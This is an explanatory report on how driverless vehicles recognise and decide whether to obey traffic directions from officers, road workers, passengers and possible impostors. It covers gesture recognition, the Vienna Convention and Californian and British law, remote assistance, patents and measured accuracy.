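# How autonomous vehicles should decide whether to obey people they cannot verify

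## The decision and the people involved

A driverless vehicle is a road vehicle whose automated system does all the driving, with nobody inside expected to take over. Several companies already run such vehicles as taxis, and in June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for them, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The operator is the company that runs a fleet and answers for it. An instruction is a gesture, spoken request or written message that asks the vehicle to do something. Instructions come from police officers, road workers, passengers, helpful strangers, pranksters and, occasionally, attackers. The vehicle usually cannot confirm who is giving an instruction or why, and it has seconds to respond.

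In an ordinary case, a driverless taxi approaches a red light at a junction. A person in a reflective vest stands in the middle of the junction and waves the taxi through.

Waymo, an American operator, published a film of a simpler case in 2019. The traffic lights had failed, and a police officer in a yellow high-visibility jacket was directing traffic. The car stopped short of the junction and waited for the officer's signal, according to Salon (2019), which relied on Waymo's description. The person in the vest is a harder case because anyone can buy a vest, and because the person is waving the car to do something that a working traffic light prohibits.

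### Four questions in one wave

The wave through the red light raises four questions, and a vehicle can get any one of them wrong while getting the others right.

1. Is the person signalling to this vehicle?
2. What does the signal ask for?
3. Is the person entitled to give it?
4. Is the action safe?

A person gesturing near an autonomous vehicle may be waving at the van in the next lane or at a colleague across the road. Human drivers judge this mostly from eye contact and the direction the person is facing. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026), a paper on vehicles that use sound as well as cameras, proposes that sirens and whistles could help a vehicle recognize when a traffic director's gestures are meant for it.

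Even after the vehicle has established that the wave is for it, the meaning is still vague. A sweep of the arm can mean "go straight on", "turn here" or "hurry up". It is also unclear where the permission ends, for example whether it covers the next red light, forty metres further on.

An entitled person is someone the law requires a driver to obey in a given situation, such as an officer directing traffic, who can overrule a red light. Entitlement depends on the person's role, the place and the moment, so even confirming the person's name would not be enough to establish it.

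Whether it is safe to obey is a further question. Readers separated these questions in their comments on *Waymo shows off how it obeys a cop redirecting traffic* (brad, 2019), a blog post about the Waymo film. One asked how the car had verified the officer, who might have been a pedestrian or a vandal. Another asked whether the officer's signal was necessary or sufficient for the car to go, and doubted that it was sufficient, because a car should not drive into cross traffic even if it "thinks" an officer ordered it to. The same reader pointed out that the car did what traffic law already requires at a dead light, which is to stop and then proceed when the way is clear. The film therefore could not show whether the gesture had made any difference.

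A direction can also be safe to follow when the person giving it isn't entitled to. For example, a lorry driver whose vehicle has broken down steps into the road and waves traffic around it. He may have no authority over anyone, but the way past is clear, so it is sensible to follow his wave.

### The people who give instructions

An unverified party is a person whose identity, role or intention the vehicle cannot confirm. Nearly everyone outside the vehicle is one, though the reasons differ between groups of people.

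Officials are police officers, firefighters, paramedics and others with public authority over traffic. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a survey of incidents in which driverless vehicles stopped badly or failed to cooperate with people, lists the cues human drivers use to recognize officials: uniforms, hand gestures, flashing lights, barricades and improvised signs. Cameras and microphones can pick up all of these, but none of them proves that someone is an official. An impostor can wear a uniform, and a real officer may be in plain clothes. Koopman (2022), in *I have to get out NOW from my autonomous vehicle*, suggests that contact with an emergency dispatcher could confirm whether a police stop is legitimate, but there may not be time for this while the vehicle is moving.

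Road workers and crossing guards have narrower authority, tied to a site or a crossing. Cones, temporary signs and parked machinery are hard to fake in quantity, and in the United States a federal initiative publishes work zones and lane closures in a form that vehicles can read, though with limited coverage. A vehicle may therefore have good evidence that roadworks exist without knowing whether the person holding the sign belongs to the crew. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the conditions for approving automated driving systems in the EU, requires a system to interact safely with law enforcement agents, road maintenance workers, emergency personnel and road inspectors, but a camera cannot confirm from clothing that someone holds one of these jobs.

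Passengers are the only people whose role the sensors can confirm directly, since anyone sitting inside is a passenger. The operator may also have the account that booked the ride. But the vehicle cannot directly observe whether a passenger is fit to decide. Koopman's examples are an eight-year-old riding alone, a drunk adult, and a teenager who wants the vehicle to stop because it is heading into flood water. The vehicle should probably obey the teenager, but it would have to judge her age and reasons from a cabin camera and a few words.

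Well-meaning bystanders have no authority but often have good information. A resident may know that the street ahead is flooded, or an oncoming driver may flash his lights to let the vehicle turn first. The vehicle can detect the gesture and check part of the scene, but it cannot determine what the bystander has overlooked, such as a motorcycle coming up behind the oncoming driver's car.

People who mean harm range from teenagers who want to see what the car does to robbers who want the passenger's phone. They differ from other people only in their intention, which no sensor measures, so a hostile person in a vest looks like a road worker until he acts. How much this matters depends partly on how common such people are. In a blog post on Waymo's film, the writer asked his sceptical reader whether he had ever heard of anyone directing traffic to cause trouble. He added that a good impostor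 would fool human drivers as well, and that if only the car were fooled, the people behind would honk and the operations centre would probably step in. That is a reasonable answer for the prank at the junction, where other drivers are around, but a much weaker one for a passenger on an empty street at night.

The classes also overlap. A passenger can be an attacker, and an off-duty officer who waves cars around a crash may have no more legal authority than a bystander, depending on the law.

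### How the vehicle turns a scene into a movement

Most driverless vehicles use designs that developed from one with four stages. Perception identifies the objects around the vehicle using data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Prediction estimates where the moving objects will go. Planning chooses a path that avoids collisions and follows traffic law. Control steers, accelerates and brakes the vehicle to follow that path. Waymo's *On The Road to Fully Self-Driving* (2017) presents the first three stages as questions: what is around me, what will happen next, and what should I do? Some newer systems use one large learned model to do the work of several stages.

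European law similarly separates deciding from executing. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) classes perceiving the surroundings and choosing a manoeuvre as "tactical" functions, and the small continuous corrections of steering and braking as "operational" ones. Deciding whether to obey a wave is tactical, while the operational functions work the same way whoever gave the order.

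An instruction fits awkwardly into this design because it arrives through perception, as a person moving an arm, but has to affect planning, where it may need to suspend a rule as firm as "stop at red". Recognising that the gesture is meant for this vehicle, and what it asks, is mostly work for perception. Prediction and planning already judge whether the junction is clear. No stage is naturally suited to judging whether the person is entitled to give the instruction. A system that treats people purely as moving obstacles will avoid the person in the vest but will not treat the wave as permission. Tandon and colleagues argue that the classic stages do not explicitly model this kind of reinterpretation. They propose that perception give planning two estimates of confidence, one for the meaning of the gesture and one for the legitimacy of the person making it.

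### Comply, refuse, stop or ask

The vehicle can respond to an instruction in four ways. It can comply, for example by crossing on red when an officer waves it on. It can refuse and continue with its own plan, such as staying behind the line when a teenager on the pavement beckons. It can make a fallback stop, for example by pulling over when flares and shouting people fill the road and it cannot interpret the scene. Or it can ask a person working remotely, who looks at the camera images and advises.

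A fallback stop means slowing, pulling over or halting when the system cannot safely continue. Engineers call the resulting state a minimal risk condition, a term from J3016, the standard vocabulary of the engineering society SAE International. Under the EU regulation of 2022, the vehicle should stop in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road, braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared unless there is a severe failure. At that rate, a car doing 50 km/h needs about three and a half seconds and 24 metres to stop.

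The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) sorts fallback stops into "park vehicle", in which the car leaves the traffic lane before stopping, and "stop-in-path", in which it stops where it is. The consortium prefers parking, but accepts a stop in the lane when a broken axle, a flooded road or solid traffic makes parking impossible. According to the summary of GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, guidance proposed for the UN rules gives a similar range of stopping places, from the lane to the shoulder to the nearest parking spot. The consortium does not count a passenger's emergency stop as fallback, because the system could still drive.

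The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), objects that the usual definition of a minimal risk condition is too forgiving. If it is whatever state the system can reach under the circumstances, every system reaches it, however badly designed. He would separate this attainable condition from the expected one, which allows for limits in the road and the rest of the vehicle but not in the driving system. If a driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane is all that anyone could expect. If a collision with a deer knocks out the sensors and the car stops in the lane because it can no longer find the shoulder, the driving system has failed, even though stopping there may be the best it can manage. By the same reasoning, the driving system has also failed if the vehicle stops in the middle of a junction because it cannot interpret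 an officer's wave, since neither the road nor a mechanical fault kept it there.

Stopping therefore carries risks of its own. It makes the vehicle less likely to hit something, but it relies on everyone else adapting to a stationary car. Drivers behind must brake or swerve, and an officer who wanted the lane clear must now deal with the stopped vehicle. In Austin, Texas, in 2026, according to one report that Tandon and colleagues cite, a robotaxi stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew. Stopping may also endanger a passenger if the vehicle stops because a man is trying the door handles.

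When a vehicle asks a human for help, it usually asks for remote assistance, which is advice from a distant person while the vehicle keeps driving itself. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023) describes it as guidance, suggestions or recommendations "without direct control of the vehicle". The definition from BSI (2023), the British standards body, also excludes fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention. In remote driving, the distant person takes over the driving task, as AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* explains. The EU regulation allows its "remote intervention operator" to confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary vehicle proposes, change the route, order a fallback stop, or, after that stop, have the vehicle move to a better spot at up to 6 km/h, but not to drive.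 Terms are less settled at the UN, where a draft text on automated driving refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to a proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs.

With remote assistance, the taxi at the red light would propose crossing and wait for a human adviser to approve. The adviser can use human judgement to interpret a person's vest and waving, but she sees the person through the vehicle's cameras and cannot inspect a badge any better than the vehicle can.

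### The two mistakes

Mistaken compliance means obeying an instruction the vehicle should have refused. For example, someone dressed as a police officer could signal a driverless taxi to pull over on a deserted street, then rob the passenger once it stops. Human drivers can be fooled the same way. Koopman cites a report of an alleged police impostor who pulled over a van full of real detectives.

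A mistaken refusal occurs when a vehicle fails to obey an instruction it should have followed, even if it never noticed the instruction. CarExpert's *Watch a driverless car get pulled over by police* describes an officer ordering a Waymo taxi out of the way while a passenger called back that the car would not let them move. The officer faced a refusal until the car obeyed by turning off, which the passengers said took less than 90 seconds.

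The officer cannot tell whether the cameras missed a gesture or the planning stage rejected it. *Evaluating Strategies for Multimodal Bidirectional Interactions between Pedestrians and AVs* (2026), a study of displays and voice commands for pedestrians, recommends that an interface distinguish at least four states: input received, intent recognised, request accepted or rejected, and response in progress. With that information, the officer would know whether to wave again or walk over.

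Neither mistake depends only on whether the person is entitled to direct the vehicle. Obeying a genuine officer who waves the taxi into the path of a bus he has not seen is mistaken compliance, but following the stranded lorry driver's directions around his vehicle is not a mistake, even though he has no such entitlement. When entitlement is uncertain, the loss from each error determines a compliance threshold. Obeying has the lower expected loss when the probability that the person is entitled is above this threshold.

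This scheme also covers fallback stops, because a vehicle that stops when unsure may still be obeying or refusing an instruction. It refuses the officer if he told it to clear the junction, and it obeys the false policeman if he told it to pull over.

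## Whom the law tells a driver to obey

Traffic law generally ranks a police officer's hand signal above a traffic light. Countries that join the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), usually called the Vienna Convention, agree to keep their rules of the road in line with it. Article 6 requires road users to "promptly obey all instructions given by authorized officials directing traffic", and those instructions take precedence over signs, lights, road markings and traffic regulations. Article 5 ranks traffic lights above signs that regulate priority, and ranks signs, lights and markings above the other traffic rules.

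If the person in the vest at the junction is an authorised official directing traffic, the taxi must therefore obey promptly and cross on red. If the person is anyone else, Article 6 does not apply and the taxi must stop at the red light. The Convention has no category for someone who is probably an official.

The drafters of Article 6 tried to prevent such doubts by requiring officials to be "easily identifiable at a distance, at night as well as by day". The article does not settle whether a driver may ignore an officer who neglects this duty, for instance by standing at an unlit junction in a dark coat, and it does not mention impostors. On a literal reading, a driver who crosses on red at an impostor's signal has disobeyed the light, and national law determines whether he is punished.

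Article 6 also recommends three gestures for national laws to adopt. An arm raised upright means stop, except for drivers who can no longer stop safely and drivers already on the junction. One or both arms stretched out sideways stop traffic that would cut across the line of the arms, as well as drivers in front of or behind the official. A swinging red light stops the road users it points towards. The list does not include the wave that sends a taxi through a red light, so a country can follow the recommendation in full and still leave that wave's meaning to custom. The official may lower an outstretched arm, and the signal presumably still holds, so a vehicle that detects only the official's current posture will miss it.

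### Officers, flaggers and crossing guards in American law

The United States has not joined the Vienna Convention, and each state has its own traffic code. Section 21462 of California's Vehicle Code requires drivers to obey traffic signals "unless otherwise directed by a police or traffic officer", or unless they need to disregard a signal to avoid a collision or in another emergency. As under the Vienna Convention, an officer's directions override signals, but with an explicit exception for danger.

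Section 2800 of the same code makes it an offence to willfully refuse a lawful order from a peace officer who is in uniform and carrying out duties under the code. Section 2815 covers school crossing guards only when they are wearing the official insignia. California therefore makes the official's appearance part of the offence, whereas the Vienna Convention only imposes a duty on the official. Washington State's code requires drivers to follow the lawful directions of police officers, firefighters and authorised flaggers, the road workers who control traffic with a sign or flag. Wearing a reflective vest would not be enough on its own to meet the requirements of any of these provisions.

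The word "willfully" protects a driver who honestly fails to notice an officer, but it offers less protection to one who notices the officer and doubts that he is genuine. California's offence of fleeing the police, in section 2800.1, requires an intent to evade. It applies only if the pursuing car is distinctively marked and shows a red light, and the officer inside wears a distinctive uniform, so fleeing an unmarked car is not an offence under that section. Police forces commonly advise doubtful drivers to slow down, switch on the hazard lights, continue to a well-lit place and call the emergency number. An officer may still object to a driver who does this.

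Impersonating a peace officer is a crime in California, but the Vehicle Code has no provision excusing a driver who believes the impostor. The driver would have to rely on a general defence such as mistake of fact, which can be weak against minor traffic charges because many of these offences do not depend on intent. In practice an officer or a judge would probably ask whether the mistake was reasonable. A human driver can leave that question until afterwards, but the engineers of a driverless vehicle have to decide beforehand how convincing a uniform must be for the vehicle to obey the person wearing it.

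### The duty when nobody is driving

Article 8 of the Vienna Convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and Article 1 defines a driver as a person. United Nations treaty records show that an amendment to Article 1 and a new Article 34 bis were proposed in January 2021 and accepted in January 2022. The new article treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules and national law on its operation, but only within the territory of the country that has those rules. The amendment makes driverless vehicles compatible with the treaty, but leaves national legislators to specify who must obey an official when there is no driver.

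California applies the duty to obey officers to autonomous vehicles mainly through certification. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to certify that its system is designed to respond to road situations in compliance with every Vehicle Code provision that applies to the driving task. For a robotaxi fleet, the manufacturer is usually also the operator. The provisions on obeying officers apply to driving, so the certification appears to cover them, although the rule does not mention them specifically.

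The certification allows a vehicle to depart from the code when this is "necessary to enhance the safety of the vehicle's occupants and/or other road users". This would let a taxi refuse to follow a genuine officer's wave if a bus were crossing its path. It might also let a taxi refuse because it thinks the officer may be an impostor, but the DMV gives no figure or test for how strong that suspicion must be.

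The manufacturer must separately certify that its vehicles meet industry standards for defending against "false vehicle control commands". The phrase appears alongside cyber-attacks and unauthorized intrusions, and seems to mean forged electronic messages. A man in a costume who waves a car into an alley has also given a false command, but a cybersecurity standard probably would not address him.

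### California's direct line to the operator

Since 1 July 2026 California has also required operators to be reachable by officials. The requirement comes from AB 1777, a 2024 state law passed after San Francisco's public safety officials complained about driverless vehicles. Manufacturers must certify that a dedicated emergency telephone line is open whenever a vehicle is on a public road, and that staff who can see the vehicle's situation answer within 30 seconds. An official next to the vehicle must also be able to reach such staff within 30 seconds through a two-way voice device. The staff must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

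Before the time limit applied, officials could wait much longer for an answer. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's vehicles made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly's background paper for a hearing, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes.

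Officials may also send an "emergency geofencing message", which tells a company to keep its vehicles out of an area. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lets them use any commonly available means of communication and identify the area in any customary way, such as by street address, junction or coordinates. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area for as long as the official specifies. Before officials start sending these messages, they notify the company, which then has 30 business days to supply the necessary information. This gives the two sides a chance to agree on how to recognise each other before an emergency.

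The regulation only requires the company to issue the direction within two minutes, and a vehicle stuck behind a fire engine may take much longer to get out. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the press release for the rules, describes a closed zone that any vehicle already inside must leave and no other may enter. It warns of permit restrictions or suspension for vehicles that violate a zone, depending on the circumstances. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department changed its definition of the closed area to match the statute after commenters objected that its draft went beyond AB 1777.

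The rules' definition of an "emergency response official" includes dispatchers, police, firefighters and ambulance crews. It is open-ended but does not mention flaggers or crossing guards, so the new telephone line does little for a road worker with a sign, and the vehicle must usually interpret that worker's directions without help. The 30-second and two-minute duties also cover only vehicles rated below 10,001 pounds, about 4.5 tonnes. A narrower DMV rule for driverless lorries requires the remote staff to follow directions from first responders and "traffic control personnel", which would include a flagger, when conditions require a detour.

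The scheme requires a voice device on the vehicle. Lawyers writing on Inside Global Tech point out that this requirement may encroach on design questions that belong to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, and that federal rules might therefore override it.

### A ticket with no driver to give it to

When a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic rule, an officer has nobody at the wheel to cite. Section 38752 of the California Vehicle Code, also added by AB 1777, lets a peace officer issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" for an alleged violation while the automation was engaged. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, on the police news site Officer.com, gives the system's start date as 1 July 2026, but the Assembly's paper gives 1 January.

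The officer writes the alleged violation, the number plate, and the date, time and place on the notice, and leaves it where the vehicle's registration and insurance papers are kept. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer has marked it as involving a clear danger of injury. The DMV may ask for video and data on the vehicle's speed, braking and steering.

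California State Assembly staff identified two weaknesses in the law. It sets no penalty for a notice, and it does not require the police to send the DMV a copy, so the department depends on the accused company to report itself. Philip Koopman told ABC7 News in *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company. He saw some merit in the argument that keeping a record of violations is motivation enough, and thought the real issue was what happens as a result. The DMV can now respond to such a record by reducing a company's fleet, shrinking its area or hours, or requiring a person on board. Previously, its only formal sanction was to remove a permit.

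Such a notice would fit poorly with a refusal to obey an officer. Section 2800 punishes willful refusal, and a driving system that never recognised the officer's gesture can hardly have refused willfully. An officer can still write a notice, because it requires only an alleged violation. But if the DMV reads the code literally, a company will be able to defend a refusal more easily the less its software detected.

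### Britain and the United Nations

In Britain, section 35 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence for a driver to disobey a constable who is regulating traffic, and section 163 requires a driver to stop for a constable in uniform. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adapts this system to vehicles without drivers. The government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel autonomously "safely and legally". The Act defines travelling "legally" as travelling with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

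A human driver must obey each constable who signals to them, but a vehicle can still pass the authorisation test if it misunderstands constables rarely enough. Individual failures can still have consequences under the Act. A company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives, a licensed operator oversees journeys with nobody in charge on board, and the regulator can issue compliance notices and fines. The Act also covers police powers to stop, direct and seize such vehicles. Much of the system awaits secondary legislation, and the government plans full implementation in the second half of 2027.

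The global regulations that the UN vehicle forum approved in June 2026 cover what a manufacturer must show before a vehicle reaches the road. Countries in the forum's 1958 agreement recognise each other's vehicle approvals and have six months to object to a new regulation, so the June text cannot bind them before the end of 2026. Countries in its 1998 agreement, including the United States, undertake to consider adopting a global rule into their own law. The forum does not decide who may direct traffic under either agreement. A vehicle approved under a shared technical standard will still need software that treats a flagger as having authority in Washington State and recognises a school crossing patrol in Leeds.

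### The federal letter of July 2026

In July 2026 NHTSA published a letter to robotaxi companies from its administrator, Jonathan Morrison. As Stumpf reported in *'Public Trust Is Earned'*, on the motoring site InsideEVs, Morrison wrote that the agency had found a clear pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. He called this unacceptable and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are "rare or extreme edge cases". NHTSA would meet the developers by the end of the year to hear how they planned to solve the problem, and would keep using its enforcement powers against companies that did not address it.

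The deadline for the meetings is therefore December. The letter's demand is backed by the agency's existing powers. So far, the agency has issued no new rule on how a vehicle must respond to an officer.

Most of the failures Morrison listed are mistaken refusals in which the vehicle did not notice what it should have responded to. Many involve no instruction from a person, as when a line of flares closes a road. None involves a vehicle obeying an impostor. This suggests that, for now, American officials have more trouble with vehicles that fail to defer than with vehicles that defer to the wrong person. But the list is weak evidence of how the two risks compare, because a letter about interference with first responders would leave out a passenger robbed by someone posing as a police officer.

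### What counts as stopping for the police

One night in April 2022, San Francisco police pulled over a driverless car that had its headlights off. It belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that then ran driverless taxis in the city. An officer walked up to the driver's window, found nobody inside and tried the door. As he walked back towards his own car, the Cruise vehicle drove across the junction, pulled over a short distance further on and switched on its hazard lights. Cruise said the vehicle had yielded to the police car and then moved to the nearest safe location for the stop, as the company intended. The officers contacted Cruise and did not issue a citation.

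The police and the company understood the instruction differently. The officer expected the car to stop and then stay still until he allowed it to move. The vehicle apparently treated the flashing lights as a request to get out of the way and then find a good place to park. Both movements would have been sensible for a human driver who had not yet spoken to an officer, but a human driver knows that the stop has begun once an officer has walked up to the window. The vehicle needed a way to detect this too, and a way to tell the officer why it was moving.

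California's new rules solve part of this problem. An officer who finds an empty car can now speak to an employee who can hold it in place. But the officer still has to signal the vehicle with lights and a siren, and the vehicle still has to detect that the signals are meant for it.

In *Automated Seizures* (2019), Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, considers a more direct method, in which police stop a self-driving car by remote command. A traffic stop is a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches and seizures. The Supreme Court held in *Brendlin v. California* (2007) that a stop seizes the passengers as well as the driver. Stopping a car driven by software is therefore still a seizure if it has passengers, because they are not free to leave. Joh worries that automated stops would change how police use this power, and thinks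 the law should address the question while the technology is still developing.

Much of the force of that argument comes from how easy remote stops would be. A conventional stop takes an officer, a patrol car and several minutes, and it puts everyone involved in some danger. Sending a command from a desk takes almost no time or effort, so the police could stop many more cars, including cars whose passengers merely interest them. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed officers to stop a car for any traffic violation they have observed, whatever their real motive. A driverless car that obeys the traffic code gives them fewer such grounds, which might protect its passengers unless legislators create a new power for remote stops.

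There is also a reasonable case for remote stops, since they could prevent dangerous chases and an authenticated message may be harder to fake than a uniform. But a remote command takes away a human driver's chance to doubt the order and continue to a lit street. California has not given police direct control. Its rules require that a company employee be able to carry out an official's direction, and that employee can at least ask who is calling. If a vehicle has an override system, police and firefighters must be able to use it.

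### Writing the rules for a machine

A planning system needs these duties in a form it can process. In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) turned the UK Highway Code, the official guide to British road rules, into a program called RoTRA. They converted its 307 rules by hand into 313 machine-readable ones. The vehicle sends the program a description of its situation, and the program returns a list of actions. Each action is labelled "must" if the Highway Code gives it legal backing and "should" if it is only a recommendation. The vehicle then decides what to do.

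A situation *s* has three parts: a context, which is either standard or emergency, a set of beliefs about the road, and a set of intentions. A rule *r* applies when

context(*r*) = context(*s*), beliefs(*r*) ⊆ beliefs(*s*) and intentions(*r*) ⊆ intentions(*s*).

A rule applies when the contexts match and the vehicle holds every belief and intention in the rule. The program collects the actions of all the rules that apply. For example, if the vehicle believes that visibility is seriously reduced, it receives "must: headlights on" and "should: fog lights on".

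The researchers tested this with two driving agents in a simple simulation. One followed every recommendation, while the other, which they called "morally bankrupt", followed only the "musts". Both stopped at red lights, but the second stayed in the overtaking lane after passing a slower car and turned right in front of oncoming traffic. An officer's direction would be a "must" in Britain, so in principle even the second agent would follow it.

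The program could give the taxi from the junction conflicting instructions. If the taxi believes that the light is red and that an officer is waving it on, the red-light rule returns "must: stop at the line", and a rule for officers would return "must: proceed". The program does not check for conflicts. Collenette and colleagues suggest that the choice is straightforward when only one of two conflicting rules is a "must", and that the vehicle may choose freely between two "shoulds", but neither suggestion covers this conflict between two "musts".

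They noticed that the Highway Code has an implicit hierarchy, in which human direction overrides temporary signs, temporary signs override permanent ones, and permanent signs override everyday rules, but they did not model it explicitly. One could add to the red-light rule the condition that no officer is directing traffic, but every other rule that an officer can override would need the same condition. One could instead create a third context for junctions under police control. Because contexts must match exactly, that would switch off all the standard rules, including those about headlights, which the officer did not mean to suspend.

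Ranking the rules is a better fix. Bhuiyan and others, cited by Collenette and colleagues, encoded Queensland's overtaking rules in defeasible deontic logic, a formal language for obligations that can give way to stronger ones. In this logic, the rule that an officer's direction overrides a traffic light can be a single statement, as it is in Article 6.

The content of an order is also hard to encode, because the program works with fixed terms, such as "headlights on", that programmers have written in advance. A short list of terms would be enough for the standard stop signals, but it would not cover the directions that officers improvise at the scene of a crash, such as reversing to the blue van and waiting there. For those, the rule would have to be open-ended, such as "must do what the officer directs", and another part of the system would have to work out the required action from a gesture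 or a sentence.

The largest difference concerns certainty. In RoTRA a belief is either in the set or not, and its designers acknowledge that the program assumes the information it receives is reliable. "An officer is waving me on" would enter as a fact, even if the probability estimated from the cameras was 70 per cent. The system would already have decided that the signal was for this vehicle, what it meant, and that the person giving it had the authority to give it. An officer's order therefore fits a "must" directive once the rules are ranked, but only after something else has determined whether the person is an officer.

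## Recognising an instruction and checking who gives it

A driving system must work out from sensor data alone whether a person in the road is an officer. Developers usually divide the task into steps. The software finds a person in the scene, tracks the body's position, classifies the gesture, decides whether the gesture is for this vehicle, and estimates the person's role. A mistake at one step affects the later ones. Software that has lost track of an arm cannot classify the gesture, and a correct classification is no use if the software misses that the officer was signalling to the next lane.

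### From a body to a role

Every driverless vehicle must detect people to avoid them, so detection is well developed. Tracking a person's pose is harder. Waymo's *Utilizing key point and pose estimation* (2022) describes neural networks that use lidar and other sensor data to locate "key points", such as the joints of the body, in three dimensions. Key points help a vehicle notice someone who is partly hidden, such as a person climbing out of a parked car, and predict where that person may go. They do not identify the person or show what the person is wearing, so the vehicle needs separate evidence of the person's role.

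A raised arm may be a stop signal or the start of a wave, depending on what the arm does next and which way the palm faces. Traffic officers often wear gloves, which hide the features software uses to tell the palm from the back of the hand. *Authorized Traffic Controller Hand Gesture Recognition for Situation-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Mishra, Kim and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by fitting a three-dimensional hand model to the camera image and classifying the gesture from the model.

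Officers also direct several streams of traffic at once, for example by holding back a taxi with one hand while waving a bus through with the other. The vehicle has to work out which road user each gesture is for. The direction the officer faces is a weak clue when two lanes of cars are waiting side by side.

The vehicle can estimate the person's role from clothing, from equipment such as a sign or a lit wand, and from position, since few people other than officers stand still in the middle of a junction. It can also watch other drivers. Their behaviour is useful evidence because each has judged the officer independently. A reader of brad's post pointed out that in Waymo's 2019 film of an officer at a dead traffic light, a car in the right-hand lane was already halfway across when Waymo's car set off. Such evidence is much weaker if the car ahead belongs to the same fleet, because both cars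 run the same software and may have made the same mistake.

Mishra and colleagues trained a detector to distinguish "authorized traffic controllers" from other people in an image. Their category includes traffic police, military police, private traffic controllers, construction workers and South Korea's "best drivers", volunteers with permission to direct traffic. By design, the detector also accepts a mannequin that road crews use to direct motorway traffic. It accepts the mannequin because of how it looks, so it would presumably also accept a prankster in the same outfit.

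### The rules in developers' patents

Patents show which rules developers have considered, though not which ones they have deployed. Delp and Caveney (2017) describe one procedure in a Toyota patent, *Autonomous vehicle detection of and response to traffic officer presence*. The vehicle looks for a "traffic officer", which can mean a police officer, construction worker or crossing guard, signalling with a hand, sign, wand or flag. It uses the officer's orientation to judge whether the signal is meant for it. If not, it continues on its planned path. If so, it compares the signal with a library of known signals and obeys if it finds a match. Otherwise, it treats the signal as an order to stop. If it still cannot recognise the signal after a set time, it may ask the driver to take over.

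A driverless vehicle has no driver to ask, so a remote adviser would have to fill that role. The procedure is also cautious only about what a signal means. The vehicle stops if it cannot interpret the officer's gesture, but drives on if it wrongly concludes that the gesture is for someone else. Stopping can also be wrong, since an officer making an unfamiliar gesture may be trying to move the vehicle out of an ambulance's way. None of the patent's 20 claims includes a check that the officer is genuine.

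An Apple patent, *Traffic Direction Gesture Recognition* (Sivaraman, 2021), adds a way to confirm what a gesture means. The vehicle compares nearby pedestrians with stored characteristics of people who direct traffic, then compares their gestures with known ones. It shows the director how it has interpreted the gesture, for example by switching on a turn signal, and watches for a response. If the response confirms the command, the vehicle carries it out. Otherwise, it goes back to analysing the gestures. The vehicle may obey a stop signal without waiting for confirmation.

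This exchange would help with an ambiguous sweep of the arm, but it would not establish authority, because an impostor can confirm his own wave as easily as an officer can. Sivaraman also allows for a passer-by who legitimately warns traffic away from a crash before the police arrive. He may have no distinguishing clothing or equipment, so the vehicle may have to recognise him by his gestures alone. Anyone who knows the gestures could then direct the vehicle. As a partial safeguard, the patent suggests that a vehicle that has detected nothing abnormal about the traffic could check whether a command is legitimate.

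The patent application *Hand Signal Detection System Using Oversight* (2023) assigns part of this judgement to a remote "oversight server". The vehicle interprets the hand signal, works out a path that would comply with it, and sends the path to the server. The server determines whether someone really is using the signal to alter traffic, and whether the path would take the vehicle outside its mapped area. Waymo may have used a similar arrangement in 2019. In an addition to his post, brad mentioned an unconfirmed report that the car in the film had detected the officer's signal but also waited for confirmation from the remote operations centre. The length of any wait is hard to judge from the film because Waymo sped it up threefold, according to GearBrain's *Waymo driverless cars now understand hand signals from police officers*.

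### What researchers have measured

Mishra and colleagues report the highest accuracy among these studies. They trained their classifier on about 40 minutes of video and tested it on another 24 and a half minutes, using six gestures: stop from the front, stop from the side, and four that direct traffic from one side to another. The classifier labelled 96.70 per cent of 35,291 frames correctly. Accuracy ranged from 94.16 per cent for one of the turning gestures to 99.27 per cent for the frontal stop signal. Most errors came at the start or end of a movement, and the researchers report that the system recognised every complete gesture.

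The system compares two frames taken 0.625 seconds apart, and its three stages need 0.432 seconds of computing on a small onboard processor. A car at 50 km/h travels almost nine metres between the two frames. The system is quick enough for an officer who is visible from a distance, but it leaves little room if the officer steps out from behind a van.

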